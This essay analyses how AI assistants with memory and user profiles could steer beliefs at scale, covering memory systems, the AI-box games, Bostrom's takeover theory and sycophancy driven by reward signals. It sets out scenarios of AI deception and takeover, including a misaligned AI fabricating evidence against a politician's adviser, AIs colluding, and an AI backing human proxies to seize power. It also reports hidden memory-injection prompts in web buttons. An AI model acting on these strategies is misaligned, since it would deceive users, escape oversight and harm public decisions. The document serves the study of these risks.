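# Mass manipulation of users by an AI that knows them individually

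## What is feared, and how an assistant comes to know its users

An AI assistant is a general conversational AI that people consult by choice, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Some AI safety researchers fear that one of these systems, with hundreds of millions of users and detailed records on each, could develop aims of its own. It could then use its position to shape what people believe, make them rely on it and shift political outcomes.

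Suppose a country will soon vote on a law that lets inspectors examine large AI systems before release. In the weeks before the vote, many people ask the same assistant about it. A bakery owner who has often complained to it about paperwork hears mostly about compliance costs. A nurse hears that the law may delay software that reads medical scans. A student who worries about surveillance hears that inspectors could gain access to stored conversations. Every statement is accurate, and each answer mentions further down that the law has supporters. But each answer makes a No vote slightly more likely, and none of these people sees the others' answers.

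The answers alone do not show why they are slanted. The AI might have developed an aim its makers did not want, such as avoiding inspection. The company might have ordered the slant. Or the model might have picked up a purposeless habit of disparaging regulation during training.

### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word in this broad sense. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. A person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

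They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

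Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, against or regardless of their interests. A person can manipulate a friend into lending money by playing on the friend's guilt, without saying anything false. Honest argument can also do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

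The nurse's case shows where the distinction is hard to apply. Suppose the assistant told the nurse that the law would delay the approval of diagnostic software by some months, that two hospitals had objected, and that a similar rule abroad had held up a useful product. All of this is true, but the assistant left out that the rule abroad had also caught a dangerous product. By the definitions above, the answer looks like rational persuasion, since it consists of relevant facts. It also comes close to misrepresentation, since it leaves the nurse with a false idea of how the law's benefits compare with its drawbacks.

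But every adviser has to choose what to mention, because nobody wants to hear every consideration on every question, and a nurse has good reason to care about hospitals. If the nurse had asked for the case against the law, the same answer would have been fair. We can't classify the answer without knowing why the assistant chose those points, and the text doesn't show that. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, gives the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

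Both papers draw on Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as intentional and covert. This definition is also hard to apply because researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen partly avoid this problem by looking at behaviour. They define a system as strategically deceptive if it can produce true statements when instructions or rewards favour them, but produces misleading ones when instructions or rewards favour those instead.

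The word "steering" avoids the dispute. It means pushing many users' beliefs or choices in the same direction without their asking for it, whether or not the system intends it. Answers about the inspection law count as steering if they lean the same way across users who never asked for a slant, whatever the cause.

A misaligned AI serves aims other than those its developers and users intend. Jones and Bergen contrast misalignment with misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI tool to cause harm. If a government or an advertiser has an AI slant what it tells users, the users are no better off than if the AI were misaligned, but whoever gave the order is at fault.

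Dependence means relying on an assistant for judgments, decisions or company so heavily that it is hard to do without. It affects how much a slanted answer can influence a user. A voter who also reads two newspapers and argues with colleagues, for example, has other chances to hear about the dangerous product. Jones and Bergen expect that people who treat these systems as assistants, colleagues or even romantic partners might come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them.

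### How an assistant builds up a picture of a person

A language model produces a reply from a stretch of text called the prompt. The exchange doesn't change the model, so the model retains no memory of the user. Whatever an assistant seems to know about a particular user has to reach the model through the prompt, and the software around the model selects what goes in. Personalisation, which means adapting answers to information the system has or infers about the user, therefore depends largely on putting the right information in the prompt.

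An assistant learns about its user first from the current conversation. With each new message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, up to the context window, which is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter reveals their job, their grievance and how well they write. The assistant can also ask questions to learn more, which Jones and Bergen list among the reasons language models could be persuasive.

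Memory is information from earlier conversations that the software stores and gives to the model in later ones. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer system. The model wrote these notes during a conversation in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

OpenAI's example is an explicit instruction, but users seem to have given few of those. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from eighty people. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained information that European data protection law classes as sensitive. The sample was small, and the participants were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded.

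Notes lose detail, so assistants also search old chats. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the stored transcripts for passages relevant to the user's question and copies the best matches into the prompt. Claude does this on paid plans, and the user can see the search happen, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT looks for earlier material only when it is likely to improve the reply.

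A user profile is a condensed description of a person, drawn from their conversations, a survey or other data. OpenAI builds one through a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through many conversations and writes a summary that later chats can use, without the user having to ask it to remember anything. The process also updates what it wrote earlier, so after the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went.

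In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen adds that profiles can include predicted preferences and patterns of behaviour as well as what a person has said. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group.

OpenAI's announcement gives an example of how a profile changes an answer. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the standard sights and evenings at the hawker centres, the city's open-air food halls. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife parks and photography, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning, and plays down the hawker centres because the user dislikes cramped seating. The request mentioned none of these preferences. This is useful for planning a holiday, but ChatGPT is also choosing on the user's behalf,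 and someone who reads only the personalised plan cannot easily tell what ChatGPT left out.

Linked accounts give an assistant material that the user never typed into a chat. Google's Personal Intelligence can connect Gemini to a person's Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos, and to their Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history. Google advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". A whole inbox will not fit in a prompt, so the software picks out the few details relevant to the question. In an example that Android Authority relayed in January 2026, a user asks about tyres, and Gemini finds the car's model in an email and the tyre size in a photograph, then takes the owner's road trips into account.

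The feature is off until the user turns it on. MacRumors reported in *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) that it reached free users in the United States in March 2026. In November, Google extended the links available in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, to Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app (Stein, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, 2026), starting with Wallet. AI Mode can read a user's financial information in Wallet but cannot move money, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026).

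### What the assistants keep, and who controls it

This description of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in late 2026 comes from the companies' help pages and Keverenge (2026), *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*. Details vary by plan and country.

| Assistant | Kept from conversations | Other material it can use | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, a summary that the system keeps updating | The user's standing instructions, files in their library, connected apps such as Gmail | Temporary chats add nothing to memory |
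| Gemini | Past chats, a summary sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences | Google services that the user has linked | Linking is off by default |
| Claude | Past chats, plus entries by topic on the user's role, projects, people, places and preferences | Tasks that the user hands to Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work, when it runs in the cloud | No health, religion or politics unless the user opts in; never identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status |

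Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts. In the case of the inspection law, its rule on politics would stop the assistant from recording that the nurse votes for a particular party, but the assistant could still store the nurse's occupation and workplace, and it would have access to any political remark in the current conversation.

Users can view and edit these records, though OpenAI warns that its memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Deletion can take several steps because the same fact can be stored in more than one place. To remove something from ChatGPT, a person may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that contains it, and disconnect the app that supplied it. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries made from it.

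Bogen's team found that some assistants said a memory was gone, but further questioning showed they were withholding it. A reader of the essay tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and could not. OpenAI now openly offers something similar. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete the fact's source.

Outsiders can write to memory as well. CJR reports that in February 2026 security researchers at Microsoft found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a person clicked the button, their assistant received hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers counted more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies. This is steering on a small scale, and it requires changing only the assistant's records, not the model.

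### One model, many separate conversations

A user's records are stored data tied to one account. They differ from the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. The weights are the same for everyone who uses that version of the model, and they contain no file on the nurse or the baker. Deleting a memory does not change the weights.

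Conversations can still affect the weights of a later model. OpenAI may train on personal users' chats and remembered information if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. MacRumors reported that Google does not train directly on a Gmail inbox or photo library but may use people's prompts and Gemini's responses. Developers often use such data in post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves, frequently using ratings of its answers. This training mostly changes how the model answers everyone.

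Separate users' conversations do not normally share memory. A popular model answers many people at once, but each conversation contains only its own prompt. Even one user's chats may not share memory, since Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and ChatGPT can do the same.

This limits the forms the threat could take. In the ordinary set-up, no single running copy of the model surveys a billion profiles and assigns each person a message. If answers lean the same way across users, the cause has to be something the conversations share. The most likely causes are the weights and the developer's standing instructions, which the software places in every prompt. Civil servants who trained at the same college may give similar advice without conferring, and copies of one model are far more alike than those civil servants are. A model with a settled aim could therefore pursue it in millions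 of conversations without its copies communicating, using each person's profile only in that person's own chats.

A manipulative assistant could reach a very large number of people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI*). Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That total leaves out AI Mode, which also has more than a billion monthly users (The Free Press Journal, *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*).

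The figures are hard to compare because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once, and many people use both products. These counts also do not show how many users have memory switched on or accounts linked. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for precaution because these systems write so much that people can review only a tiny fraction of it.

### The comparison with influence operations

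An influence operation is an organised campaign, often covert, to shift opinion through accounts, websites or media. Governments, political consultancies and firms for hire run them. The operators open social media accounts for invented people, with names and photographs, and may also set up websites that pass for local newspapers. The sites publish articles, some of the accounts post links to them, and other accounts in the network like and repeat the posts so that the message seems to have a following. The operators watch which posts spread and write more like them. They hope a real journalist, politician or popular account will pick the story up and carry it to people the fake accounts would not have reached. Language models make the writing cheaper. Jones and Bergen cite predictions that this will enlarge existing campaigns and bring in more firms that sell propaganda as a service.

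Most of this labour goes into getting people to listen at all, which is a separate problem from convincing them and is known as the attention bottleneck. An assistant largely avoids this problem because its users arrive with a question and read the reply. El-Sayed and colleagues point to two more differences between conversation and older forms of persuasion. An AI can adjust its approach to each thing the person says, and over a long relationship it can influence them in steps too small to notice. Unlike an influence operation, though, an assistant may not have anyone working towards a particular result.

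Opinion on the threat falls into three broad positions. Some hold that deliberate steering by a misaligned AI is a serious danger, because such a system would have its users' trust, knowledge of each of them and a reason to use both. Others think that ordinary training and commercial pressure could bias the answers a whole population receives without any person or AI intending it. Sceptics reply that people and politics are hard to sway. Advertisers and campaigners have been refining persuasion for generations, as Jones and Bergen note in setting out this view, and AI may add little to their best work, or may serve both sides of an argument so that the effects cancel. Evidence can at least partly address the points in dispute, which are how persuasive current systems are, what personal knowledge and long use add to that, whether models develop the aim of steering their users, whether small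 changes in individuals add up to political ones, and whether anyone would notice.

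## The case that a trusted AI could deliberately steer millions

The fear of deliberate steering grew out of the narrower question of whether people could keep a very intelligent AI safe by sealing it in a computer and talking to it only through text. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought such a system would persuade someone to let it out. Others replied that nothing it said could persuade a person who had firmly decided to refuse. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this, with a human playing the AI.

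### The AI-box games

In each game, Yudkowsky played an AI and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote up afterwards, the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. The AI player could promise anything within the story but could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release did not count. The gatekeeper would have received $10 for holding out in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July, but both gatekeepers let the AI out. The players kept their conversations secret so that nobody could read them and insist that they would have held firm.

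Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and stopped playing. Tuxedage later reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by a player who lost.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and it is hard to give them more weight than that. Only a handful of volunteers took part, and the winning arguments were kept secret, so nobody can tell whether they would work on anyone else. The rules also deny the gatekeeper some obvious defences, such as thinking overnight and asking some clever people. One reader of *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said they would do both with a real AI. Still, the games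 suggest that a person can be sure they will refuse and then give in.

### Manipulation as a route to power

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) made persuasion part of a larger theory of how an AI might take over the world. It lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning, hacking, developing technology, making money and social manipulation. An AI that excelled at manipulation could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into connecting it to the internet, and persuade governments to adopt a course of action. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI does this covertly, pretending to be docile until it is strong enough to act openly and no longer needs anyone's agreement.

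Bostrom also thinks an AI would have an advantage over human plotters, who have to worry about infiltrators and betrayal by one another. An AI that acts as a single agent faces neither risk. Copies of one assistant might come close to acting as a single agent, but only if training had given them all the same aim.

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do put together, according to Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 8*. To meet that standard, an AI would have to be better at manipulation than every party, church, newspaper and advertising agency combined. Grace also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom likens a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant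 and a mouse might be the better comparison.

Later writers put less weight on the AI's eloquence and more on its position, since a system that people defer to might not need to be exceptionally eloquent to steer them. Jones and Bergen trace their worry about deference to Burtell and Woodside (2023).

### Turning a politician against an adviser

Rushing (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. The user of an excellent assistant would have good reasons to trust it, and the danger is that they would not notice the one piece of advice that was false. Rushing thinks that people who imagine AI persuasion tend to picture a salesman instead, and that a person facing a salesman is on guard, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were.

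Rushing has run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. At one point, the AIs outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, and the players must decide how persuasive the AIs have become. Rushing believes most players guess too low. The AIs in the scenario are far more capable than the assistants of late 2026.

Suppose a trusted AI is trying to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It tells the politician so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, other evidence seems to confirm this. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves a lot to his own AI. A think-tank report, which the AI fabricated, has graphs that appear to show the adviser's foreign policy advice was consistently wrong. Constituents, some of whom don't exist, write in to demand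 action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed.

The politician responds sensibly to the accusation, looking at several kinds of evidence for it and asking for the other side. But the AI has helped shape nearly everything they see and hear about it, and the accusation looks just like the many surprising claims the AI has been right about.

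Rushing concludes that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", meaning somewhat beyond what is normally acceptable in politics. Rushing does not expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need to. The argument assumes that the AI is trying to deceive, either because a hostile state tampered with its training or because powerful misaligned AIs tend to seek power.

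### Six premises

Rushing writes mainly about governments, but much of the reasoning would apply to ordinary users as well. It comes down to six premises:

1. People believe an AI that has repeatedly been right.
2. The AI filters much of what they see.
3. It also advises the people around them.
4. Those who distrust it lose out to those who don't.
5. Small falsehoods and omissions are enough.
6. No rival AI exposes the deception in a way that people act on.

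Earned trust is dangerous only if it carries over from questions where people can check the AI's record to questions where they can't. A politician can find out who was right about an infrastructure bill once the repair costs come in, but nobody may ever find out whether an adviser was loyal. A deceptive AI could be honest about the first kind of question and lie only about the second. Spot checks would seldom catch it. If one statement in a thousand is a deliberate lie, someone who carefully checks twenty at random has about a 2% chance of finding one.

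But people don't have to extend their trust like that. A commenter on Rushing's post compares these AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political leanings. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, and democracies have survived it. Rushing replies that a human adviser struggles to influence many decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI could reach far more of them and do much of that thinking for them.

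The commenter then agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as those Rushing has in mind, but objected to calling this persuasion. The objection seems right, and it affects which evidence is relevant. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* on a study in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. But Rushing's politician might follow an adviser with that kind of track record even if it wrote clumsily.

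Filtering requires people to get most of their information through the AI, as it summarises documents, sorts messages and answers questions. Rushing thinks government is moving towards this, and cites the American defence secretary's statement in January 2026 that leading AI models would very soon be on all the department's classified and unclassified networks.

The AI's filter may not block everything, however, because the adviser works in the same building and can walk in and ask what is wrong. Rushing expects people to treat such a protest as one argument against many, and points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The comparison is awkward because the executives' business depended on that claim, whereas a politician gains nothing by losing a loyal adviser. A reader of the post offered a British case that supports both sides. Police banned Israeli fans from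 a football match, citing evidence that included an earlier visit by the team to Britain that an AI had invented. The police accepted the invention, but it came to light and the local chief apologised. Decisions that wrong somebody tend to attract scrutiny, but the nurse who asks about the inspection law is unlikely to know anyone with a reason to complain about the answer.

People normally guard against a bad source by asking others, but this fails if the others have been listening to the same AI. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 5% chance that an adviser is disloyal, and then hears six reports, each three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 97%. If all six come from one source, they count as only one report, and the chance should rise to about 14%. The politician has no easy way to tell whether the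 reports are independent.

To steer millions of people, copies of the AI would have to push the same story, though they normally share no memory between users. Rushing concedes that this makes mass persuasion harder, but suggests that copies could coordinate through shared documents. This is easy to imagine within one office, where one copy may draft a memo that another summarises. Coordinating a fabricated report and a wave of fake letters about one named man would be harder, because every copy involved must know the target and the plan.

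Copies of the assistant could steer users generally against the inspection law without any such plan, as long as they had the same aim. If the nurse checked an answer with a colleague who used the same assistant, the colleague might well repeat the same view. In this respect, mass steering is more plausible than the plot against the adviser.

According to the argument from competition, caution does more harm than misplaced trust. Rushing argues that these AIs would be so competent that anyone who kept double-checking them would fall behind, much as companies slow down when they constrain their employees more. Yet companies in a hurry still ask for two signatures on a large payment. A politician could let the AI handle routine correspondence and still investigate personally before dismissing anyone. In most political jobs, taking an extra week over such a decision would not be disastrous.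 Private users are under even less pressure, since the nurse loses only some time by reading a newspaper before voting.

Selective checking would still leave the AI free to steer people on the thousands of matters too small to check. Rushing argues that people may have to be on guard all the time against an AI that has to succeed only occasionally, and this argument is hardest to answer for these small matters.

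It is less clear that small deceptions would achieve anything large. Rushing suspects that an AI could often avoid lying outright by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, and admits to not having justified this strongly. This is plausible for a single decision. But the commenter asked what an AI could convince people of that would cause a catastrophe human advisers would not have caused anyway. Rushing had no particular answer. He suggested that many decisions might be catastrophic together even if none were alone, and that getting people to distrust particular advisers could be among them. The commenter also expected developers to control what their AIs say on the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

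This is the weakest part of the argument as it applies to governments. It is easier to see how small deceptions could add up in a referendum, where every changed vote counts towards one result, but evidence is needed to show whether they would change enough votes to affect that result.

Rival AIs could collude instead of exposing the manipulation. Rushing examines a pessimistic case in which different models collude, and regards collusion between AIs with different goals as a real possibility. Christiano, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, likewise argues that AI systems may end up coordinating effectively, so that many fail at the same time. But this is a large assumption, because two misaligned models could want quite different things, and one might gain by exposing the other.

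A rival AI can also expose the slant without intending to. If it answers the same question honestly, a person who consults both will notice that the answers don't match. Rushing doubts that this would settle much. People might lose faith in AIs generally and fall behind those who hadn't, pick a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary AI mistake. And a rival often can't help, since an AI that handles the politician's messages may be the only one that sees them. But anyone can ask several assistants about a public question such as the inspection law, so the assumption that nobody will expose the slant is weakest where an AI would be trying to influence the most people.

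### A few people in the right places

An AI might not need to win over millions. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI seeking power could choose ambitious people and help them take over a country. Its author expects a superintelligent AI to have quicker methods, but uses this one to show how little persuasive skill would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities. Twentieth-century dictators could also order their subjects to build infrastructure for war, and an AI that controlled such a ruler could have people build whatever it needed to operate without them.

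The most useful proxy might be the head of an AI company rather than a politician. AI companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so this person could give an AI access to a great many computers and to everyone who uses the company's chatbot.

The essay came out of a conversation with a friend who believed that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". When someone finds a new way to gain power, others notice and resist, just as traders in an efficient financial market buy up bargains until they disappear. Unlike a computer, which a hacker can take over suddenly, a society adapts while it is being attacked.

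The essay replies that something like this market has existed, but it has failed when political geniuses met a crisis. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have held on to power until they died. If those successes were luck, an AI could wait for luck too, as Lenin did through years of failure until war gave him an opportunity. It could also help destabilise a stable country, or wait for unemployment, which AI may cause, to do so. It could back many proxies at once, then concentrate on those who were making progress.

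Backing many proxies would improve the AI's odds. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But if each also has a 1% chance of revealing who has been helping them, at least one will almost certainly do so. An AI that works through people therefore risks being exposed by them, a problem Bostrom's single agent avoids. A proxy who wins power might also stop taking the AI's advice. The essay suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but this would give the AI leverage over a dictator only if the dictator could not run the surveillance without it.

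The author argues that recruits would be easy to find, citing "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long exchanges with a chatbot. Some of those affected have wrecked their lives for no gain. The author grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average, though more capable models might affect a wider range of people. Choosing a competent politician and keeping them loyal would be much harder. One commenter noted that the cult leader Charles Manson held his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. Another imagined several talented people becoming attached to a likeable AI of no great intelligence and then seeking power for it, perhaps on their own initiative.

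A 2025 game described in *my brush with superhuman persuasion* gives the friend's objection some support. The writer opened a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question was whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and the writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many spent the month arguing, bribing and threatening. The writer concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because more effort from one side drew more effort from the other.

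Yet the writer, who started out about 80% confident of holding out, gave in. The deciding factors were roughly $4,000 in pledges to charity and the efforts of one persistent user who came to meet the writer in person. Readers also doubted the general rule. One pointed out that peer pressure grows as more people join in, and that most advertisements provoke no opposition.

Thermostat-style opposition depends on people seeing the pressure. Both camps in the game could read each other's messages on a public page. A politician's rivals can watch the politician rise, even if they don't know who is writing the strategy. An assistant that slants its answers in private conversations gives opponents no campaign to respond to, at least until people start comparing the answers they get. The objection that societies adapt therefore applies much more strongly to the use of human proxies than to quiet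 mass steering.

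## The case that steering needs no plan

An assistant with no aims of its own could also slant its answers to millions of people. Companies train these systems partly on what users like and need those users to come back. These two incentives may be enough to shift beliefs and create dependence on a large scale.

### Time with each person

An early version of the idea appears in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) by Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He expected persuasion technology and the defences against it to improve together, leaving people somewhat worse at collectively working out what is true. The first full statement was *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing group METR.

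Barnes concedes that canvassing seems to change few minds, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Humans also evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so a stranger shouldn't find it easy to manipulate someone in a short conversation. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, though it is hard to measure. No campaign can supply every voter with a persuasive friend, because that would take too much personal time, but AI can provide that time cheaply. A system only as persuasive as a charismatic, opinionated spouse could have a large effect if people spent enough time with it.

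Barnes gives two definitions of "moderately competent" persuasion. In the first, a developer builds an AI companion for a particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is about an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to keep talking to it. The companion affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it can choose which opinions it conveys.

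The second definition describes an assistant that is very good at everyday questions whose answers the user can check. Because of this, there is about an even chance that the user turns to it for advice and expects it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they can't check. They let it filter much of what they read, for example by summarising the news, and become locked in to the product. Rushing's politician extends trust in the same way, but Barnes's assistant doesn't have to deceive anyone.

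She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible in time to matter, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. "In time" meant at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, because after that she would worry more about AIs that deliberately seek power. She called the numbers "very made-up".

Barnes also guessed that persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, was about ten times smaller than the standard scenarios of alignment failure. That figure depends heavily on how one separates the two problems. She thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would significantly involve persuasion across society, and that almost all would involve some deception.

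In a comment on Barnes's essay, Kokotajlo argued that she had concentrated on exotic possibilities. In his hypothetical example, AI lets one censor do the work of a hundred. It also doubles the effect of an hour a week of partisan media, from moving someone two percentile points along the political spectrum to moving them four. Ideologies whose supporters had these tools would then spread at the expense of the others and become more dogmatic, even if nobody ever talked to a chatbot.

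This is closer to an influence operation than to an assistant that drifts, because people are using the tools for a purpose. It also doubles the effect of each hour without getting anyone to listen for longer. Barnes's argument is about the number of hours, and the growth in use to more than a billion people supports it. That growth doesn't show how many of them defer to assistants as her definition requires.

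### The feedback loop

According to Barnes, training favours persuasion because approval is easier to measure than correctness. A company can find out whether an answer persuaded someone by asking them, but it may need an expert to judge whether an explanation was right. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about the person's opinion. She admits that what people say straight afterwards may not last or affect what they do, but companies can ask again later.

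OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such judgments enter post-training. The model writes answers, the training process scores them on several reward signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is sound. A frank answer scores 10 on the main signals and 1 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 9 and 3. If user ratings carry a quarter of the weight of the main signals, the frank answer scores higher, by 10.25 to 9.75. If they carry equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 12 to 11, and training makes the model a little more flattering to everyone without anyone having decided that it should be.

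Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

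The company's choice between versions had pushed in the same direction, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for The New York Times. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on some of its users, who preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI chose it because of the test results.

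Selecting for return visits can encourage dependence even if no one gives high ratings to answers that foster it. A return visit counts the same whether the user finds the assistant useful or can no longer make a decision without it. Both kinds of user also supply more ratings for the next round of training.

The episode also shows that a company can interrupt the loop. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI went back to a March version, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that one too sycophantic as well. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

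HH's flattery was also easy to notice. When someone jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. A slight tendency to agree with people about politics would be much harder to spot, and few users would complain about it. Training experiments have tested whether rewards like these can teach a model to manipulate, and a study of 1.5 million conversations has looked for signs of harm in ordinary use.

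### Business incentives

Social media companies have long profited from keeping people's attention. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalls in an introduction to Bogen's essay how Facebook used data to identify when users felt worthless or vulnerable, and sold that information to advertisers. A teenage girl who deleted a selfie might then see advertisements for beauty products. Toner expects AI companies to keep increasing personalisation, partly to make their products more useful and partly to lock users in.

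Bogen explains that lock-in matters so much to AI companies because language models work in similar ways, so a user can easily leave for a better one. But the new assistant won't have the old one's records. Companies that need to raise enormous sums for computing also have a reason to exploit those records to sell products or hold users' attention. Bogen thinks they could also use the records to promote political views they favour.

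OpenAI rejects the comparison. Before testing advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence answers and said it does not optimise for time spent in the app. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes a system in which a separate model chooses the advertisements and OpenAI keeps them out of conversations about politics or the user's health. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* points to earlier promises that Facebook and Google did not keep, and expects the real test to come if OpenAI struggles to reach its $2.5 billion advertising revenue target.

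Keeping advertisements apart from answers stops an advertiser from simply buying slanted answers, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to bring users back, which companies funded by subscriptions also face. A company can set a target for daily users and still honestly say that it doesn't maximise time spent. Still, these incentives mostly favour attachment to the product and don't obviously favour one party or policy over another.

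### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through ordinary incentives of this kind. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they can't function without human labor, and this influence would weaken as AI took over the work.

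Ideas have always depended on people to survive and spread. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and summarise most of what people read, an idea can spread because it passes easily through the AI. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

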